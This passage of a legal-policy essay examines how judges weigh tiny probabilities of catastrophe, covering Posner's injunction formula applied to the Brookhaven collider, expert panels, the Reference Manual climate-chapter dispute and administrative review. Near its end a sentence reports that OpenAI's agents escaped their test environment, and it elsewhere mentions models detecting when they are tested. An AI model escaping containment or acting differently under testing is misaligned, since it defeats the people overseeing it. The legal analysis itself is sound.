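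Chorn and Kovera (2019) reported a similar result with judges, lawyers and members of the public acting as jurors. They varied how consistent a psychological test's results were and how well it measured what it was meant to measure. Neither affected participants' decisions. The lawyers' failure matters most, because the main defence of the adversarial system is that the opposing lawyer will notice what the judge misses.

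Both experiments used psychology, which judges may distrust more than physics or engineering, so the results cannot show how a judge would handle a case about a collider or a frontier AI model. But the results suggest that many judges fall short of Posner's standard of being comfortable with scientific questions, and that they have trouble even with basic research methods.

### Experts who answer to the court

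Rule 706 lets a federal judge appoint an expert whom neither side has chosen. The parties can question the expert before trial and cross-examine them in court. Judges approve of this power but seldom use it. Joe Cecil and Thomas Willging of the Federal Judicial Center, the research and education office of the federal courts, surveyed federal trial judges and found that only about a fifth had ever appointed such an expert, many of them just once. Judges are reluctant to interfere with the parties' control of the evidence, and they often realize they need help only shortly before trial.

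The best-known use of the rule was in the litigation over silicone breast implants, in which thousands of women claimed that silicone had caused diseases of the immune system and connective tissue. In 1994 the manufacturers agreed to a settlement worth more than $4 billion, and the largest of them, Dow Corning, filed for bankruptcy the following year. At the time, researchers were still publishing the first large studies of whether implants caused these diseases.

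In 1996 Judge Sam Pointer of Alabama, who was coordinating the federal cases, decided to appoint a panel of scientists. He had a separate group find candidates without ties to either side, and the parties could object to them. The four he chose specialised in immunology, epidemiology, toxicology and rheumatology. They read the research that the parties submitted, searched for more, and questioned the parties' experts at public hearings. In late 1998 they reported that the evidence did not show that implants caused the diseases. Lawyers then cross-examined them on video so that judges across the country could use the testimony without repeating the process. The Institute of Medicine, an independent scientific body, reached much the same conclusion in 1999.

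The panel gave Pointer a careful reading of the whole literature by people with no client, which the parties' experts could not have provided. But its neutrality was hard to maintain. The plaintiffs' lawyers discovered that one member had had dealings with a manufacturer while serving on the panel, though Pointer refused to disqualify him. The panel's findings also came four years after the settlement.

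A panel on catastrophic risk would probably have fewer studies to review. The implant scientists could use studies comparing women with and without implants, but a panel on AI might find that the important studies did not exist or that the company owned them. A judge can order the company to hand over documents and test results. Two years would also be too long to wait if the company kept building in the meantime. A panel would therefore be most useful alongside a temporary injunction that paused the riskiest step. The judge would have to decide whether to grant that injunction before the panel reported.

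A quicker option is a technical adviser, who explains the science to the judge without testifying. In 1996, Judge Robert Jones in Oregon appointed several for his breast implant cases, and by the end of the year he had excluded the plaintiffs' experts on whether implants cause disease. But when an adviser speaks to the judge in private, mistakes can go uncorrected. A judge can reduce this risk by having the adviser put the advice in writing and letting the parties respond.

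Australian judges often have experts testify together. The experts first meet without lawyers and write a joint statement of what they agree on. In court they sit side by side, answer the judge's questions and question each other. This resembles the round table Posner described, except that the parties still choose the experts. It would suit a dispute like the one over cosmic rays, in which each side had specific replies to the other that cross-examination might have spread over several days. It also exposes false balance, since an expert who disagrees with all the others has to explain why to colleagues who understand the subject. But a persuasive speaker can dominate such a discussion as easily as a cross-examination, and American judges seldom use this method.

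### The manual on the judge's shelf

Judges can turn to the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* for background. Pielke (2026), in *Who Actually Wrote the Climate Manual for Federal Judges*, traces it to a study of the federal courts that Congress ordered in 1988. The Federal Judicial Center published the first edition in 1994 and produced the latest with the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. Nancy Gertner, a retired federal judge, told Eos (*Climate Science Has No Place in Scientific Reference Manual for Judges*, 2026) that she read it to supplement, "and sometimes to supplant", what the lawyers told her.

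The Federal Judicial Center's *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence, Fourth Edition* (2025), dated 31 December 2025, was the first new edition in about 15 years and added chapters on computer science, AI and climate science. Baker and Hobart (2025), in *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence*, write that judges "do not need to be coders" but do need to know which questions to ask. They suggest asking what a system was built for and whether someone is now using it for something else, whether the person deciding the case understands its limits and biases, and whether its output is authentic and reliable enough to be evidence. They also want judges to record any part an algorithm played in a judicial decision.

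These questions suit a case about facial recognition or a faked video. Baker and Hobart pay particular attention to bias and to algorithms that predict human behaviour because they expect both to lead to litigation. A judge deciding whether a developer can keep control of its AI agents would need different questions, such as how testers tried to make the safeguards fail and whether the model could detect that it was being tested.

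The chapter also shows how hard it is for lawyers to summarise a technical field. Its authors, both trained as lawyers, write that AlphaGo, the Google program that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016, improved without training data. That version began by learning from records of human games, and only a later version learned without them. The mistake would rarely matter in court, but few judges could catch it. The authors also warn that the field would change before the guide was printed.

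### The dispute over the climate chapter

On 29 January 2026, less than a month after the climate chapter was published, the attorney general of West Virginia and 26 other attorneys general wrote to the Federal Judicial Center to demand that it withdraw the chapter (McCuskey 2026). They objected mainly that it took sides in pending lawsuits by cities and states that want oil companies to pay for climate damage. They said the chapter, by Jessica Wentz and Radley Horton, treated disputed claims as settled, ignored dissenting experts, and gave judges a three-part test for deciding whether a defendant's emissions had contributed to an injury. They called this expert opinion delivered to judges outside the courtroom, where no litigant could answer it.

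Eight days later the Center's director, Judge Robin Rosenberg, removed the chapter. She informed the attorneys general in a single sentence, without giving a reason (Rosenberg 2026). Printed copies will omit it too, according to the West Virginia Attorney General's *Federal Judicial Center Confirms Climate Chapter Removal, Responds to West Virginia-Led Coalition*.

Wentz and Horton (2026), in *Authors’ Defense of the “Reference Guide on Climate Science”*, replied that the only finding they had presented as settled was that humans are warming the climate. For particular effects, they had reported how confident scientists were. They had relied heavily on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research, but general acceptance is a *Daubert* factor, and American judges had cited the panel in at least 48 opinions. They had also described criticisms of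 the panel. The attorneys general wanted the guide to include five dissenters picked by the Trump administration. The dissenters' report had not been peer reviewed, and a federal court found that their group had been formed unlawfully.

Other contributors supported them, and in Inside Climate News' *Scientists, Engineers and Legal Experts Condemn Partisan Attack on Scientific Reference Manual*, 28 contributors to the manual protested against political interference. Wentz told ProPublica that no one disputed the science of warming in any of the major climate suits she knew of, and that bias came from suppressing scientific information. David Faigman, a law school dean, said in Eos that, by comparison, someone writing a guide to the measles vaccine has no duty to include people who oppose vaccination.

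The chapter's authors had a much stronger case than the attorneys general on the cause of warming, because a guide that presented it as an open question would have misinformed judges. How much of a particular loss a court can blame on a particular company is a harder question, and closer to what the lawsuits are about. The attorneys general had a stronger complaint about who had worked on the chapter. In a letter that the Montana Department of Justice (2026) sent to the National Academies, 21 of them pointed out that the chapter's authors thanked Michael Burger for his feedback. Burger represents Honolulu in its suit against energy companies.

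Burger's role now appears to have been larger. Pielke (2026), in *"Behind the Scenes" at the National Academies*, describes emails that congressional investigators released in the autumn. The National Academies had first invited Burger to write the chapter, but in March 2023 the committee overseeing the manual decided that he should not, because of his litigation. It also warned Wentz and Horton that bias might surface in the discussion of attribution. Burger told them the next day that he would keep contributing "behind the scenes", and he later edited a draft. Wentz had publicly denied that he wrote any of the text. Pielke, a long-standing critic of the chapter, calls this ghost authorship, which is a stronger charge than editing. Even if Burger only edited, the committee had identified a conflict of interest and failed to keep him out of the work.

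Political pressure had grown before those emails came out. Clark (2026), in *National Academies backtracks on disputed climate science chapter, will review process*, reports that Republican attorneys general asked the administration to revoke both institutions' federal grants, and that President Trump ordered officials in July to examine the National Academies' funding. Justice Elena Kagan, who wrote the manual's foreword, testified that she had not read the chapter. On 7 August the Academies also removed the chapter from their own website. *NAS to Conduct Process Review of Chapter in Reference Manual* (2026) describes the National Academy of Sciences' review of the chapter as a review of procedures, not of climate science. The Academy announced on 15 October that the review was starting, and had published no result by early December.

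The Federal Judicial Center could have kept the uncontroversial science, disclosed Burger's role and asked new authors to rewrite the section on attribution. Instead it deleted the whole chapter without explanation, which left judges with less information and future authors without guidance on what to avoid. The deletion also showed that a group of litigants could get a chapter removed within days.

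The same dispute could easily arise over AI. Florida and seven of the eight states that sued OpenAI in October had signed the January letter. If the manual ever includes a chapter on losing control of AI systems, those states may want judges to read it, and OpenAI could object using the states' own argument that courts should not endorse one side's science while a case is pending. Authors would also be hard to find, because many of the people who know the subject best work for AI companies or have campaigned against them.

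### What a judge has to know, and when

Experts can explain black holes or machine learning to a judge during a case. But in the experiments, judges did not react to a missing control group, and a judge who does not know why control groups matter is unlikely to ask about one. The most useful knowledge is therefore about methods: what a comparison needs to show a cause, when a model can be trusted, and why an absence of accidents is weak evidence of safety when a technology has rarely been tried. These ideas apply equally to a virus, a reactor and an AI agent, so a judge would only have to learn them once.

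There is some evidence from antitrust law that modest training helps judges. Baye and Wright (2011), in *Is Antitrust Too Complicated for Generalist Judges?*, examined American cases from 1996 to 2006. The losing side was less likely to appeal when the judge had taken basic training in economics, and more likely to appeal when the case turned on complex economic evidence. Appeals are a crude measure of quality, and judges who volunteer for training may differ from other judges. Still, the pattern is consistent with the idea that a short course improves a judge's work, although complex cases remain hard. A permanent technical judge, trained in science, might handle those cases better.

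A case is a better place for a judge to learn the facts of a field, if there is time, than to learn its methods, because the lawyers explaining those methods each want to win. Judge Pointer's expert panel took about two years. A judge considering an emergency order against an AI developer may have a few days, enough time to read a chapter of the Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence but not to appoint a panel.

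## Weighing a tiny probability against an enormous loss

A judge with a few days to rule on an emergency order has to weigh a small chance of disaster against the certain cost of stopping work. In the American federal courts, the test comes from Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, which the Supreme Court decided in 2008. Environmental groups wanted to restrict the Navy's use of sonar in training off southern California because they thought it injured whales. The Court ruled for the Navy and held that anyone who asks for a preliminary injunction must show four things:

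- They will probably win the case.
- Without the order, they are likely to suffer irreparable harm.
- The balance of hardships favours them.
- The order would serve the public interest.

The appeals court had been willing to act on a "possibility" of irreparable harm, which the Supreme Court thought too lenient.

### Posner's formula

The four requirements leave a judge to work out how a strong showing on one should affect another. Posner had offered a method in 1986 in American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products, a dispute between a maker of surgical staplers and its distributor. He wrote that a judge should grant the order if

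P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

P is the probability that the plaintiff will win at trial, so 1 − P is the probability that the defendant will. Hp is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the judge refuses the order, and Hd is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the judge grants it. The left side is the expected harm from wrongly refusing the order, and the right side is the expected harm from wrongly granting it.

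Suppose a distributor has a 40 percent chance of winning and would lose $10 million while waiting for trial, whereas an order would cost the manufacturer $3 million. Multiplying each side's loss by its chance of winning gives $4 million for the distributor and $1.8 million for the manufacturer, so the judge should grant the order even though the distributor will probably lose the case. Judge Luther Swygert dissented, objecting to reducing a flexible body of law to a mathematical formula.

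P measures the strength of the legal claim, though in a case about a catastrophe it is easy to mistake it for the chance of the disaster. That chance is part of Hp, which becomes p × L, where p is the probability that the disaster happens before the trial ends and L is the loss if it does.

### The Brookhaven collider in numbers

Posner valued the loss from human extinction at $600 trillion. As Parson explains, he doubled six billion deaths to allow for people who would never be born, and valued each life at $50,000. Two teams of physicists had published upper limits on the yearly chance that Brookhaven's collider would create a runaway strangelet, partly by reasoning from the Moon's long survival under cosmic rays. The limit was 1 in 500 million according to a team at CERN and 1 in 500,000 according to Brookhaven's own reviewers.

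Multiplying by $600 trillion gives an expected loss of $1.2 million a year on CERN's limit and $1.2 billion on Brookhaven's. For the harm to the laboratory, suppose that a year's delay would cost $250 million, Posner's figure for the collider's yearly benefits. This is generous to the laboratory, because Posner thought the figure a gross exaggeration and a delay postpones most discoveries without destroying them. If the trial takes a year, the formula shows how good the opponents' legal case has to be:

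| Yearly chance of disaster | Value of each life | Expected loss | Chance of winning the opponents need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 million | $50,000 | $1.2 million | over 99.5% |
| 1 in 500,000 | $50,000 | $1.2 billion | over 17% |
| 1 in 500,000 | $2 million | $48 billion | over 0.5% |

A judge who believed CERN's limit would almost never stop the machine, while a judge who believed Brookhaven's limit would stop it if the plaintiffs had a one-in-five chance of winning.

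The last row follows from Posner's rule. He normally valued a life at millions of dollars, and cut that value a hundredfold only for risks below one in a million, because he thought people hardly care about risks so small. Brookhaven's limit is above one in a million, so the cut should not apply. Parson found none of Posner's arguments for the cut persuasive. Johnson objects that people killed in an accident are just as dead however improbable it was.

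In his published calculation, Posner instead considered whether the collider was worth running at all. Over ten years he estimated $2.1 billion in benefits, $1.7 billion in costs and $500 million in risk, for a net loss of $100 million. He assumed a yearly chance of 1 in 10 million, which was between the Brookhaven and CERN teams' limits. But Parson notes that Posner took Brookhaven's limit from an early draft, which put it at 1 in 5 million. Using the later figure would raise the risk from $500 million to $10 billion, and using CERN's would lower it to $10 million. Johnson repeated the calculation with slightly higher benefits and a value of $35,000 per life, which he considered equally defensible, and got a net gain of $1.1 billion.

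All these figures treat an upper limit as if it were an estimate. Brookhaven's reviewers meant that the chance was no higher than 1 in 500,000, and for theoretical reasons most experts thought it was far lower. Using the limit is still a reasonable precaution, and it gives a laboratory a reason to do research that would lower it.

Unfortunately, it also gives a laboratory a reason not to publish a limit on the probability. Johnson's 2021 article *Uncertain Risk, Science Experiments, and the Courts* describes a talk at CERN in which a listener praised the physicist John Ellis for never using the word "probability". Ellis agreed that this was deliberate, and the listener explained that critics multiply any probability by the number of people who might die. CERN's chief scientific officer told a reporter that officials were instructed to call the probability zero, not very small. A judge can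 order a defendant to hand over its internal estimates only if they exist.

### Two rules that settle every case in advance

If L is large enough, the probability hardly matters. If the end of the world is an infinite loss, any probability above zero produces an infinite expected loss, and the judge must stop the project. The federal appeals court in the Kentucky mining case, which refused to gamble with human life "at whatever odds", reasoned in much the same way. A finite value does not help much. Johnson multiplied $129,000 for each year of life by six billion people and the five billion years before the Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable, and got $3.87 trillion trillion. A one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction is then an expected loss of $3.87 trillion, far more than any collider is worth. An opponent of a vaccine laboratory or a telescope could win just by describing a disaster that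 nobody can rule out.

Defendants can use the same arithmetic. Stephen Hawking called the Large Hadron Collider vital if humanity was not to "stultify and eventually die out". If a court accepted even a tiny chance that he was right, stopping the collider would also carry an enormous expected loss. If the possible loss is unlimited on both sides, a court can't use the formula to choose between them.

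Under *Winter*, by contrast, the plaintiff loses before the judge reaches the balance of hardships, however many people might die, because a harm with a chance of 1 in 500,000 is not likely on any ordinary reading. Justice Ginsburg, who dissented, pointed out that courts had sometimes accepted a lower likelihood of harm when the plaintiff's legal case was very strong, and she did not think the majority had forbidden this. But a plaintiff who relies on her reading has to reconcile it with the majority's wording.

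Some courts used a more lenient test before *Winter*, and Johnson applied it to the collider in 2009. Plaintiffs had to raise "serious questions" and show that the hardships tipped sharply in their favour. Human extinction would be a far greater hardship than halting the physicists' work, so the result depended on whether the questions were serious. In 2011 the Ninth Circuit ruled that plaintiffs could still raise serious questions instead of showing probable success, but had to show that irreparable harm was likely. English courts require only a serious question to be tried before they weigh the consequences of granting or refusing an order.

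A plaintiff might get around *Winter* by identifying a different harm. In a 1989 environmental case, Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, reasoned that people have a deep instinct not to tear down projects once they have built them. If officials commit themselves to a dangerous project before studying it, that commitment is itself a harm, and that harm may well be likely even when the disaster is not. The argument is stronger when a machine is still being planned than when it is built and awaiting its first experiment.

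Judges do sometimes weigh estimated probabilities and costs. In 1997 opponents tried to stop NASA from launching the Cassini space probe, which carried 32.8 kilograms of plutonium as a power source, because an accident might spread the plutonium through the atmosphere and cause cancer. A federal judge in Hawaii considered the estimates and let the launch go ahead. NASA could draw on a long record of rocket launches, but no such record exists for strangelet disasters.

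### When the safety argument may be wrong

Even a carefully calculated probability can mislead a judge. In *Probing the Improbable*, the Oxford researchers Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out that an expert's figure is the chance of disaster if the expert's argument is sound. The full probability has to include the possibility that it isn't:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|¬A) × P(¬A)

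X is the catastrophe, and A means that the argument is sound. The expert gives P(X|A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. P(¬A) is the probability that the argument is flawed, and P(X|¬A) is the probability of the catastrophe if it is flawed.

Suppose an expert calculates that the risk of disaster is one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument contains a serious flaw. If it does, the chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000. The possibility of a flaw then contributes a risk of 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the expert's figure. Lowering the calculated risk to one in a trillion would barely change the total.

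Part of CERN's cosmic-ray argument is that very dense stars called white dwarfs have survived. Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote CERN's main paper on black holes, calculated that if colliders could make dangerous black holes, a particular white dwarf would have had less than a 1 in 10⁴⁰ chance of surviving. A judge should not treat this as the chance that the collider is dangerous, because a mistake about the star's age or about how black holes behave is vastly more likely than that.

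Ord and his colleagues collected evidence of how often careful people make mistakes. Researchers retract at least 6 per 100,000 papers in the life sciences, hospital staff miscalculate 1 to 2 percent of drug doses, and one study found errors in about 11 percent of the statistical results in two leading journals. These figures don't measure the error rate for CERN's safety work. Many statistical errors don't change a paper's conclusion, and CERN's paper probably received more scrutiny than most.

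Physicists have made serious technical mistakes. In 1954, American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield five megatons. They had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would stay inert, but it fed the reaction and the yield was 15 megatons. Fallout killed a crew member of a Japanese fishing boat outside the exclusion zone. In 2007, a magnet unit for the Large Hadron Collider exploded during a test. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) quotes the director of the laboratory that built the magnet unit, who was "dumbfounded" that four engineering reviews had missed a simple balance of forces.

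The hardest term to estimate is P(X|¬A), the probability of catastrophe if the safety argument is wrong. Johnson uses an illustrative 1 in 10 or 1 in 100 chance that CERN's safety assessment is wrong, and says that this mostly determines the ceiling on the risk. That is true only because the ceiling assumes the worst case, in which a flawed argument means certain destruction. Yet when an engineer finds an error in the calculations for a bridge, the bridge usually stays up. Johnson accepts that nobody could act on a ceiling of 1 in 10, because people would have to abandon all advanced experiments and "maybe never leave the house again".

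A second safety argument can lower the total risk considerably. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, and they fail independently, the chance that both fail is 1 in a million. A judge should therefore ask whether a laboratory's arguments share data, theories or authors, because one mistake could then defeat them all.

### Judging the people who say it is safe

Johnson concludes that judges should stop trying to calculate the risk and ask how far they can trust the assessment. A judge cannot check the physics, and the assessment may depend on laws of nature that the experiment is supposed to discover. But courts assess people and organisations every day. Johnson's 2021 version of the test has five parts:

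- **Theory.** How new are the ideas behind the safety argument, and are specialists still debating them?
- **Workmanship.** How complicated is the argument, how many untested assumptions does it make, and where do its data come from?
- **Credulity and neglect.** Do the organisation's culture and deadlines make it hard for people to raise doubts or take warnings seriously?
- **Independence.** Do the assessors work for the project, or would they benefit from it?
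- **Honesty.** Is there any sign of fraud or invented results?

Johnson models the question about culture on the space shuttle disasters. Before Challenger's 1986 launch, engineers warned that its seals might fail in the cold, but managers went ahead. After Columbia broke up in 2003, investigators blamed NASA's culture as much as the piece of foam that had damaged the wing. An outsider could have noticed how managers treated warnings without knowing how to calculate the strength of a seal.

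CERN does badly on the question about theory because its safety argument has changed. In 1999 physicists said that no accelerator in the foreseeable future would be powerful enough to create a black hole. Two years later, theorists showed that the Large Hadron Collider could create one if space has extra dimensions. CERN's next review, in 2003, relied on the theory that small black holes evaporate. In 2004 a respected pioneer of that theory questioned it. By 2008 CERN had a new argument, that some kinds of black hole would grow too slowly to matter and that the survival of white dwarfs ruled out the rest. Johnson thinks a judge could reasonably doubt CERN's description of this as "firmly established theory".

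He points out that the safety argument relied on eight white dwarfs, and that the measurements of five came from a single paper. The astronomers who measured them did not know that anyone would use their results to certify a machine as safe. A CERN employee and a physicist who was about to take up a visiting position there wrote the 2008 paper. The panel that endorsed it had at most one outside member and worked in the last months before the collider was due to start.

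Independence matters partly because physicists may accept more danger than other people would for the sake of an experiment. The physicist Adrian Kent noticed that Brookhaven's reviewers had put the chance of destroying the Earth at no more than about 1 in 10,000 and said this left "a comfortable margin of error". US agencies often consider a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing one person unacceptable. The reviewers later revised their report and withdrew their judgment about what level of risk was acceptable. In 2009 Johnson gave the reviewers' limit as 1 in 5,000, which he later corrected.

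Johnson also suggests comparing what scientists say about their own experiments with what they say about other risks. The physicist Lisa Randall called the danger from the collider negligible, but wrote that financial regulators should prepare for unlikely disasters and beware of experts with conflicts of interest. This comparison proves little, because Randall had good reason to worry more about banks. Financial crises happen regularly, while cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years without disaster.

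### The risk of condemning sound science

CERN's physicists disliked the proposal. Cartlidge (2010), in *Law and the end of the world*, reports that Ellis compared Johnson's article to the prosecution in a television courtroom drama and did not see how a court could avoid asking whether the science was right. Don Lincoln, a physicist who worked on one of the collider's experiments, feared that a project's fate would "rest on a silver tongue instead of a scientific fact". In response to the charge of bias, CERN's spokesman said that the panel's study had been peer reviewed and that a committee of scientists from outside CERN had examined the safety case.

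Ellis also called the safety reviews "a foregone conclusion", which Johnson later treated as apparent confirmation that CERN had decided the answer before the reviews began. Ellis's full answer is less damaging. He meant that the cosmic-ray argument always refutes new speculation, and he added that people were entitled to see CERN prove it. Still, someone who expects every review to reach the same result is not the best person to conduct one.

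A more serious problem is that most frontier research would do badly on these tests. The theory is new because the field is new, few outsiders understand it, and almost everyone qualified to review it hopes the experiment will go ahead. CERN's changing arguments can also be a good sign, because its physicists took criticism seriously and replaced a weak argument with a stronger one. A laboratory that had defended its 1999 position for a decade would have looked more consistent but been less trustworthy. Johnson insists that defendants must sometimes be able to win, but he doesn't say how well they must do on the tests to win.

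*Probing the Improbable* distinguishes P(¬A), the chance that a safety argument is flawed, from P(X|¬A), the chance of disaster if it is. Johnson's questions help a judge estimate the first but are almost no help with the second. For example, a conflict of interest at a paint factory is no evidence that paint could destroy the planet. A judge should therefore require a scientifically plausible account of how the disaster would happen before asking Johnson's questions. The collider's critics had part of such an account, since mainstream theorists had said that the machine might make black holes, but they had much less support for the claim that the black holes would last and grow.

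A poor result is also better grounds for ordering a new assessment than for banning an experiment. Kent wanted scientists to agree on an acceptable level of risk in advance, and experts with no stake in the project to assess it early. The physicist Francesco Calogero proposed that one team try to prove an experiment dangerous while another tried to assess it objectively. A judge could order a short delay to the experiment to allow either kind of assessment.

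In *Safeguarding the Far Future*, a doctoral thesis inspired by the collider dispute, Arvidsson (2023) builds this idea of delay into the test by asking whether a risk assessment is "at present" as reliable as it should be. His four factors closely follow Johnson's original four, which did not include fraud, but he uses evidence about the scientists mainly to support doubts about their work. For example, a culture that silences critics makes it more likely that an error has survived. He does not propose an automatic ban, and an international agency, rather than a court, could apply his test.

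Arvidsson's emphasis on time makes sense in a dispute where one side has only just published its evidence. Wagner and Sancho, who sued over the Large Hadron Collider, asked for at least four to six months to examine CERN's new safety review. Arvidsson doubts that they were qualified to do so but considers the request reasonable, because other people had found mistakes in earlier safety papers. For example, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the argument that the Earth's long survival shows that natural collisions are harmless. The argument fails because any observers would find themselves on a planet that had survived, even if such disasters were common. Tegmark and Bostrom then made a better calculation using the Earth's relatively late formation, and still found the risk to be very low.

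The weak point in Arvidsson's version is his argument that assessors need to be especially reliable when humanity's whole future is at stake. If the required reliability keeps rising with the size of the loss, no assessment will ever be good enough, and an infinite loss will make this standard unusable, as it did the cost-benefit formula. A fixed period of review by independent critics would at least give the laboratory a test it could pass.

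### Thresholds in Germany and Australia

In 1978, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court had to decide how much safety a constitution can require. A farmer had challenged the licence for a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, a type of reactor that produces plutonium. An administrative court doubted that the country's nuclear law was specific enough to allow one. The Constitutional Court upheld the law, reasoning that if legislators had to rule out every danger with certainty, the state could hardly license any technology.

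The court still set a demanding standard. Officials may license a reactor only if, according to the latest science and technology, serious damage is "practically excluded." All citizens must accept any uncertainty beyond the limits of "practical reason" as part of living in a technological society. This approach disregards sufficiently remote dangers, however large the possible loss, so nobody can win a case merely by multiplying the loss by its probability. But the standard sets no numerical threshold, and the judgment comes largely from the experts whose reliability may be in dispute. The Kalkar reactor was finished but never operated.

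In February 2010, the same court refused to take up a complaint from a German woman who wanted her government to oppose the Large Hadron Collider experiments at CERN. It held that she had to explain coherently how the experiments could cause the damage and address the scientific arguments against her, and that a general distrust of established physics was not enough. The size of the feared disaster did not excuse her from these requirements, the judges reasoned, because otherwise people could block any research project by warning of something terrible enough.

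The two German rulings place the burden on different parties. A reactor's operator must satisfy the licensing authority before the reactor starts, but someone who wants the government to stop a foreign laboratory must first explain why the danger is possible. That standard is much easier to meet than the one in *Winter*, which requires showing that harm is "likely", and it makes the judge consider at least some of the science. American judges resolved collider suits without examining the safety studies.

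Telstra v Hornsby Shire Council (2006), an Australian case about a phone mast, offers the clearest sequence of steps. Residents of a Sydney suburb feared radiation from the mast, and the council refused permission for it. Telstra, the phone company, appealed to the Land and Environment Court of New South Wales. Chief Judge Brian Preston had to apply the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious environmental damage.

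Preston ruled that the principle applies only if there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, backed by some scientific evidence, and considerable scientific uncertainty about that threat. If both conditions are met, the burden shifts to the developer to show that the threat does not exist or is negligible. A developer who fails to show this does not automatically lose the project, because the precautions must be proportionate to the threat and need not remove all risk. Telstra won because the first condition was not met. The mast's emissions would be a tiny fraction of the national safety limit, and the residents' fear, though genuine, was not evidence of a threat.

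Johnson's questions would work best after the burden has shifted in this way, because by then the plaintiff has shown that the danger is scientifically plausible and the developer is asking the judge to rely on its assurances. It is fair to ask who wrote those assurances, which assumptions nobody has tested and what happened to earlier versions. The collider's opponents might not have been able to show that the danger they feared was plausible. The states suing OpenAI would have a better chance, at least on the danger of further break-ins, because OpenAI's agents have already escaped their test environment.

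## Reviewing the regulators who judge the risk

Chief Judge Preston could decide for himself whether Telstra's phone mast was safe enough, because his court rehears planning decisions in full. American judges can rarely do the same with a federal agency's decision. They usually review only whether the agency acted lawfully and gave adequate reasons.

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 tells courts to set aside an agency's decision if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The Supreme Court explained those words in a 1983 case about car safety. Officials had dropped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts because they expected most carmakers to install belts that people could detach. They had never considered requiring airbags alone. The Court ruled against them and said an agency can fail by relying on factors that Congress did not want it to consider, overlooking an important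 part of the problem, giving an explanation that contradicts the evidence, or reaching a conclusion too implausible to attribute to expertise.

The judge normally applies this test to the documents the agency had when it decided, without hearing new witnesses. Whether the agency wins can therefore depend more on how carefully it made and explained its decision than on whether the technology is safe.

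### Bazelon and Leventhal

A judge must understand some of the evidence to tell whether an explanation contradicts it. In a case about leaded petrol, judges famously disagreed about how much they need to understand.

Refiners had added lead to petrol since 1923 to improve engine performance. In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered them to cut it in stages, under a law that let the agency restrict any additive that "will endanger" public health. Manufacturers argued that this required proof of actual harm. Such proof was scarce, partly because people also absorb lead from food and old paint. A three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, struck the rule down two to one. The full court reheard the case and upheld the rule five to four.

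Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote for the majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976). He reasoned that the agency could act on a significant risk without waiting for harm, since a hurricane can endanger a town and still leave it unscathed. He then reviewed the medical studies. In one neighbourhood, women who lived about 4 metres from a highway had roughly a third more lead in their blood than women who lived farther away. The manufacturers pointed to a second neighbourhood, where distance made no difference. Wright answered that even the nearest women there lived more than 30 metres from the road, and that most of the lead had left the air by that distance.

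David Bazelon, the court's chief judge, voted with Wright but thought judges should stay out of such details. He said scientific review by "technically illiterate judges" was "dangerously unreliable". He wanted courts to insist instead on a process open enough for scientists and the public to find the agency's mistakes.

The case gave Bazelon good evidence. The first three judges had accused the EPA of "clear errors of judgment", and nine judges then split almost evenly over the same studies. The dissenters could quote scientists elsewhere in the government who thought the EPA's evidence was weak. A judge who misreads a study may be unable to tell, and judges with opposing views, including political ones, can each find a plausible reason to prefer the study that suits them. Judges can spot a missing procedural step much more easily. A judge who knows no toxicology can still establish that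 an agency kept a key report secret, and ordering the agency to publish it lets people who know the subject examine it.

Harold Leventhal, a former agency lawyer, also voted with Wright, but thought Bazelon was close to giving up the job of reviewing agencies. Leventhal summed up his own position as "Restraint, yes, abdication, no." He argued that Congress had given agencies broad powers on the understanding that courts would check how they used them. Judges already learned technical background for patent cases, and reviewing an agency was less demanding because they had to decide only whether its conclusion was rational.

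Leventhal's best argument is that procedure cannot show whether an agency's answer is any good. An agency can publish every study, hold a hearing and reply to each critic, and its replies may still miss the point. In the highway dispute, a judge who refused to look at the distances could have confirmed that the EPA had an answer, but not that the answer made sense. Leventhal preferred no review at all to this "charade", in which a court's approval may lead the public to believe that somebody has checked a decision when nobody has.

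In practice the two judges' positions were closer than they sounded. Bazelon accepted that courts could overturn an irrational scientific decision, and Leventhal accepted that courts should uphold a rational one even if they disagreed with it. Few state judges in the survey could explain falsifiability or error rates, which suggests that Bazelon was right about judges' weaknesses. But many judges could follow the argument about the highway once a lawyer had explained it.

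Extra procedure also slows rules that protect people. The EPA first announced in January 1971 that it might restrict lead, and the court upheld the rule only in March 1976. Giving the manufacturers a right to cross-examine every government scientist would have delayed the rule further. The EPA turned out to be right about the danger. As refiners used less lead, the average level in Americans' blood fell by more than a third between 1976 and 1980.

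### Nuclear waste and the frontiers of science

Four months after the lead case, Bazelon applied his approach. The Vermont Yankee nuclear power station would produce well over 100 pounds of radioactive waste a year, some of which would stay dangerous for hundreds of thousands of years. The Atomic Energy Commission, which licensed reactors, had decided to assess waste disposal for all of them in a single rule. At a two-day hearing, opponents could speak and submit documents but could not cross-examine the Commission's experts. Bazelon wrote that the hearing had not tested the issues properly, and his court struck down the part of the rule on waste.

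The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. Rehnquist (1978) held in *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* that courts generally cannot make agencies follow more procedures than Congress requires. He reasoned that if judges decided afterwards which procedures would have been best, agencies could not predict what courts would accept, and would hold something like a full trial over every rule to be safe. He also doubted that more procedure automatically produces better evidence.

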